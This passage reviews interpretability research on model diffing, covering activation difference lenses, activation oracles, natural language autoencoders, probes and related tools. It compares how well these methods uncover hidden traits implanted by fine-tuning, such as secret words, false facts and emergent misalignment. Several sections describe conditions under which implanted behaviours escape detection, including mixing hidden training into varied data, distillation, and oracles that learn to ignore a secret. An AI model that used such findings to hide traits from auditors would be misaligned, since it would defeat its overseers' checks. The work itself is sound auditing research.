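The cat-loving model is evidence that the trace can reveal more than the subject of the training text. The model acquired its love of cats from training data that contained only sequences of numbers, with no apparent connection to cats. Patchscope ranked "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" among its top ten tokens, and the agent identified the preference without sending any prompts. This evidence comes from only one model because no other openly available model of this kind showed its trained preference reliably.

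### Why unrelated text shows the difference

Minder and colleagues think the constant shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by always representing baking, even before a text's subject is clear, and nothing in the training data penalises this.

They tested the idea by removing the shift and measuring the loss. If δ̄ is the averaged difference vector, the matrix P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ/‖δ̄‖² picks out the part of an activation that lies along it. They ran both models on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned model's activation **h**_ft with

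P**h**_ref + (I − P)**h**_ft,

where **h**_ref is the reference model's activation and I is the identity matrix. For example, if δ̄ points along the first axis, **h**_ft is (5, 2) and **h**_ref is (1, 3), the result is (1, 2). The first number comes from the reference model, and everything else stays as it was.

Replacing the shift direction made predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested, so the shift does help with that text. On ordinary text, it made predictions better in a Qwen and a Llama model, as expected if they had overfitted. It made predictions slightly worse in Gemma 3 1B, but so did replacing control directions, probably because fine-tuning had moved this model's activations so far that any replacement disrupts it. The control directions were differences between the reference model's own activations at two random positions. Purely random vectors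 would have been too easy a comparison, because a network may barely use those directions.

If uniform data cause the shift, mixing in varied data should weaken it. The researchers kept 40,000 documents containing the false facts and added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. Even the smallest addition reduced the traces considerably. With equal numbers of documents and web samples, no agent averaged above a 2. The shift vanished almost immediately in Llama 3.2 1B as web text was added, but some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B at every amount tested.

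Some of this reduction may have come from weaker learning, because the added text also made the models less likely to treat the false facts as true, especially the Llama model. Separating the two explanations would require models trained with and without the extra text that show the behaviour equally strongly. Szablewski and colleagues attempted this kind of matching for different training methods.

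The lens detected minimal or no traces of ordinary chat training, and partial traces in models adapted to a somewhat wider domain. Minder and colleagues conclude that the traces seem specific to narrow fine-tuning. When they instead used the base models from before chat training as the reference, the agent's grades on false-fact models did not differ significantly. The narrow training came last and dominated the vector.

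ADL is therefore much better at revealing a narrow target behaviour than a broad one, and finding nothing doesn't show that a model had no further training. A developer who mixed a hidden behaviour into a large and varied dataset might leave no constant shift. The paper concludes that success on narrowly trained model organisms may not carry over to realistic models, and it recommends mixing as much unrelated text into the training data as possible without losing the behaviour.

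### Activation oracles

ADL gives an investigator lists of tokens and garbled text to interpret, whereas an activation oracle is meant to answer questions about a vector directly. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) builds on LatentQA, a method for fine-tuning a language model to take activations as part of its input. The oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of added weights.

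A question to the oracle includes the number of the layer that the activations came from and one placeholder token for each vector, as in "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers change the activation **h** at each placeholder to

**h** + ‖**h**‖ · **v**/‖**v**‖,

where **v** is the vector they want to know about. If **h** has length 10 and **v** has length 2, they multiply **v** by 5 before adding it. This lets one oracle read activations from different layers, and differences between activations, without any adjustment. It also discards the length of the vector. A large difference between two models and a tiny one in the same direction look identical to the oracle, so someone who wants to know whether the difference exceeds ordinary variation between training runs has to measure that separately.

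The oracle is trained on about a million examples of three kinds of task. In the first, it answers questions about a chatbot's instructions, such as what tone the assistant is using, from activations recorded during a conversation. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the third, it receives the activations for up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts the tokens that came before or after them. The third task needs no labels, so examples can come from any text. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

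The oracle's training activations all come from the original model, so applying it to a fine-tuned copy tests whether it can report something that the original model never represented in that way. It also tests whether the oracle does more than reconstruct the input text, which earlier work on such readers gave reason to doubt. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. They asked for details that were not in the prompt, such as the person's favourite food. Accuracy was low, but oracles for the three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

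The researchers also tested 20 secret-word models, fine-tuned from Gemma 2 9B on data that was 90% ordinary chat. The oracle identified the exact word 21% of the time from the fine-tuned model's activations, without subtracting the base model's. The best earlier method that used the model's internals identified it 4% of the time. The researchers tested two other kinds of secret as well, and the oracle matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three.

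For model diffing, Karvonen and colleagues replaced ADL with an oracle in Minder and colleagues' investigation procedure. The oracle received the difference vectors and a fixed question, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?", and the investigator read its answers. They tested six models trained on bad medical advice, risky finance or extreme sports, with ordinary chat as half of the data. The oracle and ADL both averaged about 2 out of 5, slightly ahead of chat-only agents. A 2 may have been close to the maximum, because only one of the six models had become broadly misaligned and the higher grades require noticing that something is wrong with the model. The oracle was more practical because it needed no tuning, while finding the right steering strength for ADL took about 100 trial responses per model.

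The main weakness of oracles is that they often answer even when their confidence is low, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. Karvonen and colleagues report frequent mistakes. If an oracle states that a model was trained on financial advice, an examiner cannot tell from the wording whether the answer is based on the activations or is only a plausible guess. A token list at least shows the alternatives and their ranks. The oracle also does not explain how it reached an answer, so the examiner has to check it by other means.

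### Oracles that learn not to report a concept

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles performed worse when trained on activations from the model under investigation. They built 20 secret-word models from Qwen3-8B, using five words. Half of the models gave hints about their word, and the other half refused to help anyone extract it. They then trained a separate oracle on each model's activations, using the same questions and training method, and one more on activations from the original Qwen3-8B.

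The effect was largest for the hint-giving models whose fine-tuning data contained only the game. These are the rates at which the oracles recovered the secret, averaged over five kinds of prompt:

| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

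Training the oracle on any secret-keeping model made it worse, and training it on one with the same word made it much worse. All the oracles performed poorly on the models that refused to help, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

To check that the blind spot was in the oracle, Bersia and Gaintseva trained further models to keep two secrets, "leaf" and "moon". An oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. An oracle trained on a "moon" model did the opposite, although both oracles received the same activations.

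Information about the secret seems to reach the oracle's activations but not its answer. A probe on the oracle's activations at a late layer identified the secret far more often than chance, while the logit lens at the same layer often ranked the secret word low. Removing the oracle's added weights from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the right word again. The probe result is the weakest part of this evidence. Similar probes on the secret-word models themselves were trained and tested on examples from the same models, so they could succeed by recognising a particular model rather than its hidden concept.

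A plausible explanation is that the secret was present in all the activations the oracle trained on but never helped to answer a question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. The experiments don't test this directly. If this explanation is right, the oracle could also learn to ignore other constant features of a fine-tuned model, including the shift that ADL relies on. Finding nothing unusual with an oracle trained on the suspect model is very weak evidence that nothing is there. Training the oracle only on the reference model, as Karvonen and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

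The 94% in the table is much higher than the oracle's 21% on Gemma, but the two are hard to compare. The Gemma models had trained on mostly ordinary chat. Bersia and Gaintseva also recorded activations over the model's whole reply, which in one setting was a hint. An oracle that could reconstruct the hint might guess the word as a human player would. Hints can't account for all of the recovery, though, because it remained strong for the hint-giving models when the reply was deliberately uninformative.

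### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle on questions requires researchers to know the right answers, which limits what it learns to report. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns to describe activations without any such answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation **h** and writes a description *z*. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The verbaliser's reward is

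*r* = −‖**h** − AR(*z*)‖²,

where AR(*z*) is the rebuilt vector. If both vectors are scaled to length 1, this equals −2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. Suppose an activation comes from a recipe for lemon cake. If "a text about food" leads to a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the original, the reward is −1. If a more specific description brings the similarity to 0.9, the reward is −0.2. Reinforcement learning makes the descriptions that earn more reward more likely, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from whatever the verbaliser writes.

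The reward doesn't require readable English, so the two models could do just as well with a private code if both learned it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this by first training both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text that produced each activation, and then penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far during reinforcement learning. Training on the summaries alone lets the pair explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and full training raises this to 60–80%.

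The descriptions also contain invented details. For example, the verbaliser may name a king who isn't mentioned in a text about a dynasty. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and confirm them with other methods. Anthropic used NLAs this way to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

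### Applying NLAs to differences

NLAs train on the activations of a single model. The difference between two models' activations is unfamiliar input because it lacks what all of the model's activations have in common. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether published NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B could verbalize such differences.

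They first tested the NLA on vector arithmetic within one model. In the classic example, subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". They made about 30,000 such combinations from activations and had the NLA describe the results. When the activations came from the words' own positions, 80–87% of the descriptions named the expected word, and the subtracted word almost never appeared. The rate was still 77–82% in cases where the NLA never mentioned the expected word when describing the added word ("woman" in the example) alone. The descriptions therefore reflect the result of the arithmetic, which they must do before they can be trusted to describe a difference between models.

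The NLA must also work on the fine-tuned model's activations. After light fine-tuning, it generally reconstructed them about as well as the original model's, though quality fell noticeably for the Llama models. A version of Qwen trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code, differed too much from the original for the NLA to be usable. Comparing that pair would require a new NLA, which would be expensive.

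The main test used 20 secret-word models for each of the four original models, 80 in total. Each fine-tuned model and its original received the same 20 neutral prompts, none of which mentioned the secret or the game. The NLA generated four descriptions of the activation difference at each token position, and the researchers counted a hit if at least one contained the secret word.

Hit rates depended heavily on token position. They were highest in the opening part of the chat prompt, which contains formatting tokens and a short instruction ("You are a helpful assistant.") before the user's message. Rates peaked at the formatting tokens around the instruction for Qwen and Llama, at the formatting tokens that open the user's turn for Gemma 3 27B, and at the word "a" in the instruction for Gemma 3 12B, which had the weakest results overall. Within the user's message, the rates for individual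 models were mostly below 30%, but fewer models scored zero. The tokens that open the assistant's reply were the least informative. Larger models didn't consistently have higher peak rates. Qwen 7B had a higher peak than Gemma 12B, and Gemma 27B had a higher one than Llama 70B.

In these models, an activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so the user's message can't affect activations at earlier positions. An examiner using these positions doesn't need to guess which prompt might trigger the behaviour or have the fine-tuned model generate any text. But all 20 prompts give the same difference vector at each of these positions, so hit rates there tend to be close to either 0% or 100% for any one model. For the same reason, an examiner should look at several positions.

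It is less clear why the secret is so readable there. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in tokens that refer to the model itself, such as the word "assistant". This fits poorly with their finding that the start of the assistant's turn is the least informative part. The overfitting account is another possible explanation, which they didn't test. If fine-tuning teaches the model to represent its secret constantly, the shift should be easiest to read before the user's message adds other content.

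The NLA for Qwen mentioned "book" in 40% of cases for models that were hiding a different word, so its success on the "book" model means little. The same problem was milder for "song". For most other words, the NLA's descriptions included the secret much more often for the model hiding it than for the rest. Anyone using an NLA on an unknown model would need a similar comparison with other fine-tuned models, because a word that appears in every model's descriptions is not evidence about how this one was trained.

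Secret words suit this kind of test because there is a single right answer. For a broader target behaviour, the researchers used three versions of Qwen2.5 7B with emergent misalignment and Minder and colleagues' investigation procedure. Only the chat-only agent could send prompts, up to five of them. The average grades out of 5 over five runs were:

| Training data | ADL | Activation oracle | NLA | Chat only |
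|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All three ways of reading the difference beat the chat-only agent on every model. ADL, the only one that needs no training, had the highest average grade, and the NLA had the lowest of the three. The order of the three methods already differs from row to row, and it could easily change because the test used only three models, all built on one original. The grades for ADL and the oracle are well above the 2 that both averaged in Karvonen and colleagues' test, perhaps because half of the training data for the models in that test was ordinary chat.

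The NLA's descriptions suggest why its grades were lower. They usually open with the genre and format of a text, which Blasi Núñez and colleagues attribute to the NLA's training, and mention the subject only in passing. One began "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure". Because the label recurred in nearly every description and the subject in only some, the investigator took the label for the main finding and gave too little weight to the partial information about the subject.

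The researchers also adapted the NLAs by training them further on differences, using six secret-word models along with the word arithmetic. They added a bonus to the reward whenever a description contained the right word. On seven models with new secrets, the share of descriptions naming the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma 3 12B. The bonus requires knowing the secrets of the six training models, so the method is no longer purely unlabelled. The adapted NLA was also trained on the same kind of model it was tested on, and whether the improvement extends to other target behaviours is unknown.

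## Same behaviour, different training method

Most of the test models in the previous section acquired their trait through only one training method. The false-fact models, for example, were trained on synthetic documents. A tool that does well on such models may be detecting traces of the training method as much as the trait. Szablewski and colleagues therefore used seven different methods to give models the same traits, adjusted the training until the models showed each trait about equally often, and measured how well four tools could identify the traits. No other published experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the training loss.

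### Three traits and seven methods

The traits are the eight false baking facts, the preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examines 19 of the models. In one example, a model with the submarine habit is asked for the launch year of the German battleship Bismarck, and adds that U-boats were intensifying their blockade at the time.

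Six of the methods start from a finished chat model and use one of three kinds of data:

- demonstrations, which are chats where the assistant shows the trait (cross-entropy loss)
- synthetic documents that convey the trait indirectly (cross-entropy loss)
- preference pairs in which only the preferred response shows the trait (DPO loss)

Each kind comes in an unmixed version, with trait data only, and a mixed version, with an equal amount of unrelated data.

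The seventh method, integrated training, puts the trait into the model's original post-training. OLMo's developers have published all of its training data, so Szablewski and colleagues could take the model from before its DPO stage and rerun that stage. They changed or added preference pairs so that 1.2% to 2.4% of the roughly 378,000 pairs carried the trait. This imitates how a trait might arise from a quirk in ordinary training data rather than from later fine-tuning.

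Three traits, seven training methods and two base models (OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B) make 42 models. Two more data orderings for the OLMo baking models add 14, and a second set of OLMo submarine models, trained on synthetic data, adds five, for a total of 61.

### Matching the behaviour

The researchers adjusted the training until the models showed each trait at similar rates on one set of prompts. They then measured the rates on 435 other prompts per trait, using a language model as judge. On these prompts, nearly all the models had rates within 6 percentage points of the integrated model's for the same trait. The exceptions were the OLMo baking models trained on documents, which showed the trait slightly less often. On 1,000 everyday prompts, the average rate was 0.14%.

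Equal expression required very different amounts of training. Among the unmixed baking models, it took 960 documents, 2,688 preference pairs or 3,584 demonstrations.

Szablewski and colleagues also checked whether the models' answers to unrelated prompts revealed the trait. An investigator model that wasn't told the trait read these answers and guessed what each model had learned. Its guesses were almost always wrong, except for the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so the researchers left those models out of their main results.

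### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens treats a vector from the middle of a network as if it were already in the format of the last layer. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, first converts the vector. For layer ℓ, it uses the matrix

J(ℓ) = the average over many texts of ∂**h**(last) / ∂**h**(ℓ),

whose entries give how much each number in the last residual vector changes when one number at layer ℓ changes slightly. Multiplying **h**(ℓ) by J(ℓ) estimates what the vector will contribute by the end of the network, and the output layer then turns the result into a ranking of tokens.

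Suppose the vectors have two entries, the output layer reads "cake" from the second, and the later layers swap the two. A vector of (1, 0) at layer 7 then becomes (0, 1) by the last layer. The logit lens does not detect "cake" in (1, 0), but the Jacobian lens applies the swap first and ranks "cake" highly. J(ℓ) is an average, so it is only approximately right for any particular text. At the last layer there is nothing to convert, so the two lenses give the same result.

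### How the tools were scored

For activation oracles and steering, an investigator model proposed traits without being given the right answer. A judge marked each oracle proposal right or wrong and rated each steering proposal from 1 to 5. The oracle worked on prompts unrelated to the trait and received only general requests to describe the activations. Each model's oracle accuracy is based on 240 guesses.

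The judge that picked out the relevant tokens for the two lenses knew the trait, so the scoring was not blind. The score is the total probability of those tokens, averaged over positions. If the only relevant tokens at a position were "submarine", with a probability of 10%, and "naval", with 5%, the score at that position would be 15%.

Szablewski and colleagues estimated a noise floor by applying the judge for one trait to models with a different trait. For example, any relevant words the submarine judge finds in a baking model can't be evidence of submarine training.

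Two choices somewhat inflate the scores. Each score is the best result from two or three layers, and an examiner who didn't know the trait couldn't tell which layer was best. The researchers also didn't remove trait-related chats from the text they used for steering and the lenses, so some activations may come from conversations about food or war.

### Large differences and unstable rankings

The table gives the expression rates of the OLMo models and their logit-lens scores, calculated from the difference between each model and its reference:

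| Method | Baking: expression | Baking: lens | Italian food: expression | Italian food: lens | Submarines: expression | Submarines: lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 30.6% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 2.4% | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed | 29.7% | 0.03% | 12.9% | 1.9% | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| DPO, unmixed | 28.5% | 0.07% | 14.5% | 0.9% | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 29.0% | 0.01% | 9.2% | 0.1% | 76.6% | 16.2% |
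| Demonstrations, unmixed | 30.6% | 0.04% | 11.3% | 0.09% | 75.2% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 24.4% | 2.1% | 14.0% | 0.1% | – | – |
| Documents, unmixed | 23.4% | 2.4% | 11.5% | 0.04% | – | – |

The submarine models' scores differ by a factor of 20, although their expression rates (how often they show the trait) are within 6 points of each other. Expression rate can't explain the difference, since the model that mentions submarines most has the lowest score. Among the baking models, those trained on documents have by far the highest scores and the lowest expression rates.

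The best method for one trait can be among the worst for another. Unmixed demonstrations gave the highest score for submarines and one of the lowest for Italian food. The other tools also ranked the methods inconsistently across traits. Changing the base model from OLMo to Gemma mostly preserved the ranking for Italian food but changed it substantially for baking. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, so the differences between methods are probably not due to chance in a single run. But the researchers could test this only on the baking models, and the tools worked poorly on most of those.

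### Models that are harder to read

Integrated training came closest to a consistent result. Under activation oracles and steering, the integrated models scored lowest or second-lowest for essentially every trait on both base models. The paper notes one exception under the logit lens, a score of 2.4% for Italian food. But that score comes from layer 7, where no Italian-food score is above the noise floor, according to an appendix.

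Distillation made models even harder to interpret. Szablewski and colleagues used each of their trained models as a teacher and trained a fresh student on its answers to prompts about the relevant subject. Their other teachers were untrained models that had only been told to show the trait, and together the teachers produced 96 students. Teacher and student always had different base models, because otherwise a student might have picked up the trait through hidden patterns in the data, as the cat-loving model did from sequences of numbers.

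When models expressed the trait at matched rates, activation oracles identified it 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in students of trained teachers. Among the students, accuracy was 28.9% when the teacher was trained on demonstrations, 21.7% when it was trained on documents, and 5.6% when it was trained with DPO. The 5.6% is close to noise, since the oracle's noise floor reached 6.4% in one comparison. Even the integrated models averaged 10.8%.

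One possible explanation is that the original training data are written in an unnatural style, and both the style and the trait affect the activations. A student is trained only on its teacher's answers, where the trait appears in otherwise ordinary text. Distillation also takes far less compute than rerunning a post-training stage, so Szablewski and colleagues recommend it for making difficult test models.

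### Mixing, sparse autoencoders and reference models

Minder and colleagues found that mixing even a little unrelated text into the training data greatly weakens the traces of fine-tuning. Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent effect when they compared models matched on how strongly they expressed the behaviour. In eight comparisons on OLMo, mixing substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, substantially raised it in two and made little difference in four. Wang and colleagues repeated Minder and colleagues' token test on the baking models trained on documents and found that about 25% of the tokens were relevant with mixing and 22.5% without it. They found almost no relevant tokens for any of the other baking models, so this kind of trace depends heavily on the training method.

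The matching itself may explain part of the disagreement, because Minder and colleagues' mixed models also learned the false facts less well. Szablewski and colleagues' mixed data had a separate flaw, since about 36% of the dataset that supplied the unrelated chats consisted of duplicates.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave little usable signal. Szablewski and colleagues applied a published SAE to 12 of the Gemma models, took the features that fine-tuning had strengthened most, and calculated the fraction whose labels related to the trait. On general prompts, only one model exceeded the noise floor, scoring 6.2% against a floor of 5.7%. All five submarine models exceeded it on military prompts, but an examiner would already have to know the subject to choose those prompts. The test covered one SAE at one layer, and each noise floor was based on only seven control scores.

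All the results so far use a reference model, and the tools did much worse without one. When the logit lens was applied to the submarine models' own activations instead of the differences, every score was below 0.1% and none exceeded the noise floor. The ranking of the training methods also changed, with the integrated submarine model going from the lowest score in its group to the highest. For activation oracles on the Italian-food models, the large differences between training methods nearly disappeared without a reference.

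### The loss or the data

The seven methods use only two losses, so much of the variation must come from something else. Mixed and unmixed demonstrations use the same loss, but their scores for submarines are 16.2% and 68.7%. All the students were trained with cross-entropy on chats, but the oracle's accuracy on them still depended strongly on which teacher wrote the chats. The researchers also trained new submarine models on synthetic data, with the same methods and similar expression rates, and these models were generally harder to read than the originals.

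The best comparison of losses is between unmixed DPO and unmixed demonstrations, because each demonstration consists of the prompt and preferred response from a preference pair. For submarines, the two models have almost the same expression rate and used the same learning rate, but demonstrations give a lens score more than three times as high. For Italian food, DPO gives a score about ten times as high. The loss may well affect the activations, but not in a consistent direction. Even this comparison doesn't completely isolate the loss, since DPO also learns from the rejected responses, and the submarine models needed 368 examples with DPO and 1,040 with demonstrations.

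The activations of these models therefore reflect both the trait and how the model acquired it. But the tools' task was to name the trait, not the loss. A lens score of 68.7% means that the top tokens were mostly about submarines, and a list of naval words doesn't show that the model learned from demonstrations. The size of the score doesn't identify the method either, because training on documents produced the highest scores for one trait and training on demonstrations did so for another.

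It is unclear how far these results extend to large models. Szablewski and colleagues say models with 1 billion parameters are probably too small for sophisticated behaviour, and the traits they studied are harmless stand-ins for behaviours like deception. Their integrated training covers only the DPO stage, and they expect traits introduced at earlier stages to be even harder to detect. They also didn't vary the expression rate within a trait, so the experiment can't show how much that rate matters.

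Models matched on one behaviour can also differ in others. Both baking models, the unmixed DPO one and the one trained on mixed demonstrations, gave false facts in about 29% of their answers about cake. Wang and colleagues tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions whose answers a language model grades out of 10. The original OLMo scored 5.34, the DPO model 5.30 and the demonstration model 3.85. Some of the differences inside the models may therefore come from general damage to their abilities.

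### The missing sorting test

Finding out whether activations reveal the loss would require a different task. Researchers could take eight models with the same trait and similar expression rates, four trained with DPO and four with cross-entropy on the same preferred responses, each with its own random seed. They would remove the labels and ask a person or program to use the activations to sort the models into two groups of four. A random guess would have a 1 in 35 chance of being right. Giving the same task to a second person or program with access only to the models' answers would show whether the activations added any information. Repeating the test on a new trait would show whether the method depended on the trait.

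No published study appears to have run this test, although two from 2026 come close. Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to 19 of the OLMo models without a reference. After adjusting for differences between traits, they found that a randomly chosen DPO model had a 96% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen cross-entropy model. Ranking the models for one trait by this score would therefore separate the DPO models from the cross-entropy models almost perfectly.

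The sorting was not blind, because the judge needed to know the trait to calculate the score and the researchers knew which models belonged to which group. The scores are also tiny, like those Szablewski and colleagues found to be no higher than noise. The activations may not have been needed to tell the groups apart. In the same comparison, the DPO models had a 90% chance of scoring higher on a general-knowledge test and an 88% chance on MT-Bench. The lens may have detected how much of the original model's ability each model had kept, which anyone could measure from the models' answers.

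Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, trained Qwen3 1.7B to call software functions, using cross-entropy for four runs and DPO for four others. In each model, they used SAEs to find which features at layer 14 tended to be active together with which features at layer 22, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. The distance between two models is the fraction of all their links that only one of them has. If two models share 9,700 links, for example, each has 300 that the other lacks, so the distance is 600/10,300, or about 0.058.

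After 29 training steps, the cross-entropy models were at a distance of 0.057 to 0.062 from the original model, and the DPO models were at 0.032 to 0.036. The ranges don't overlap, so distance alone separates the eight models by the loss they were trained with. The DPO models' distance was about the same at 60 steps, so more DPO training doesn't seem to close the gap.

Two cross-entropy runs that differed only in their seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, more than half their distance from the original. Two DPO runs were 0.030 to 0.033 apart, about as far as each was from the original, so the effect of DPO was hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs. Even rebuilding the same model's links on a different type of GPU changed the result about as much as changing the seed did.

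Chen and colleagues matched the number of training steps but not what the models had learned. Their measure also records only how far a model has moved from the original model, so an examiner might mistake a very lightly trained cross-entropy model for a DPO model. The main comparison used only one base model and one task, and it requires the original model as a reference.

The source of the training text could matter more than the loss. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning and DPO with online reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from answers it has just generated. Online reinforcement learning consistently made internal activity stronger and more diverse, but DPO did not. The paper attributes the differences mainly to where the training answers come from, and changing how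 randomly the model sampled its answers had effects that fit this explanation. The models were again not matched on behaviour. If the explanation is right, a sorting test would have to use training text from the same source for both losses, or it might group the models by the source of their text instead.

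## Probes: activation readers trained on labels

A probe is a classifier trained on labelled activations. Researchers usually train one on activations from a single model, to detect a property of the text or of the model's answer. If they have several models whose training they know, they can also train a probe to recognise the difference between them, instead of hoping that a tool such as the logit lens will reveal it.

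### From activations to a yes or no

For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe turns an activation vector **h** into a probability:

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The probe learns only the vector **w** and the number *b*. With **w** = (2, −1) and *b* = −1, the activation (3, 1) gives 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 and a probability of 0.98, while (1, 2) gives −1 and a probability of 0.27. For more than two labels, a matrix replaces **w** and the probe returns a probability for each label.

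Training adjusts **w** and *b* to minimise cross-entropy on labelled activations from one layer, and leaves the model itself unchanged.

High accuracy shows that the property is decodable, meaning that a weighted sum of that layer's activations predicts it. It doesn't show that the model uses the property. If the earlier network with two hidden units has its readout weights set to (1, 0), the second unit no longer affects the output, but a probe can still read it perfectly. Decodability also doesn't show that training targeted the property, since probes score well even on randomly initialised language models.

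### Control tasks and raw inputs

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that read activations from ELMo, an early language model, and label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so "cake" might always count as an adverb. Knowledge of grammar is no help with random tags. A probe that gets them right must have memorised which tag goes with which word. They define

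selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe had a selectivity of 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 percentage points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units was just as accurate, but its selectivity was 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units left accuracy at 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6 points.

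Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe reached 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on a network with ELMo's word vectors but untrained layers above them. The second layer's accuracy was barely higher than the untrained network's, but its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 20.6 for the untrained network and 26.0 for the first layer. This suggests that the probe on the second layer relied less on recognising individual words.

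*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a lookup table can solve control tasks, because each word always has the same tag, whereas real tags depend on context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a model with random weights and found that accuracy dropped substantially. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the model's activations and the probe's capacity to memorise, so selectivity is useful as a warning but does not measure either one cleanly.

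For a probe meant to recognise a model's objective, the natural control would assign random labels to models instead of words. Suppose researchers have ten models trained on false baking facts and ten trained to prefer Italian food. They shuffle the labels, retrain the probe, and test it on new text from the same 20 models. If it still scores well, it has learned to recognise individual models. Researchers can avoid this by testing the probe on models left out of its training. Each model counts as only one example of an objective, however many texts come from it.

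A raw-input baseline is a simpler check. Researchers train the same probe on the model's input instead of its activations. If the probe does as well on the input, the activations have added nothing that it could use.

### Predicting the training feedback

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, used probes to test whether a model had learned the feedback it was fine-tuned on. They used DPO to fine-tune some small language models to be helpful and harmless, and others to be toxic. They then had Llama 3 8B rewrite texts in positive, neutral and negative versions. A sparse autoencoder processed the activations of the five MLP layers that fine-tuning had changed most, and a probe used the result to classify each text as one that the training would have rewarded or penalised. Accuracy was at least 99.80% for every model.

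The probes classify text well, but their accuracy doesn't distinguish the models by objective. Probes scored almost perfectly on both the helpful and toxic models, even though the two had opposite target behaviours. The researchers had swapped the labels for the toxic models. A probe can learn "toxic text is good" as easily as "toxic text is bad", because both labellings depend on the same distinction between texts. The reported accuracies all come from fine-tuned models, and a model with neither kind of training might well have given similar ones.

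A harder test asked for the size of the reward. Marks and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three models to write positive text. The reward came from VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4:

reward = (sum of the words' ratings) / 5, limited to the range −10 to 10.

A text with "loved" (2.9) and "great" (3.1) and no other rated words would get a reward of 1.2. The probe learned to predict the distance between a word's activations and those of a neutral word in the same sentence, with a plus sign for positive words and a minus sign for negative ones. It wasn't trained on the rewards themselves. If the model had learned the ratings accurately, the probe's predictions should rank words much as VADER does.

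The probes ranked words only slightly better than chance. The best of the three models reached a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.093, where 1 means identical rankings and around 0 means unrelated ones. That score corresponds to putting about 55% of word pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes were better at predicting sign, which they got right for 76–82% of positive words and 84–92% of negative ones.

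A probe's error can look like a discovery about the model. One probe gave "precious" a value of −0.81, although its rating is 2.7. Either the model had learned the wrong value for "precious" or the probe had misread the model, and the accuracy figures don't show which. Marks and colleagues found that one model's probe was more accurate for words that the model wrote often, which is consistent with the model not having learned the rarer ones.

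The researchers also tested whether the models used the relevant features, by zeroing the sparse autoencoder features that GPT-4 had picked out as seemingly related to sentiment. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. So the evidence that these features matter to the trained behaviour is much weaker than one would expect from the 99.80%.

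### Twenty rewards and one decoded turn

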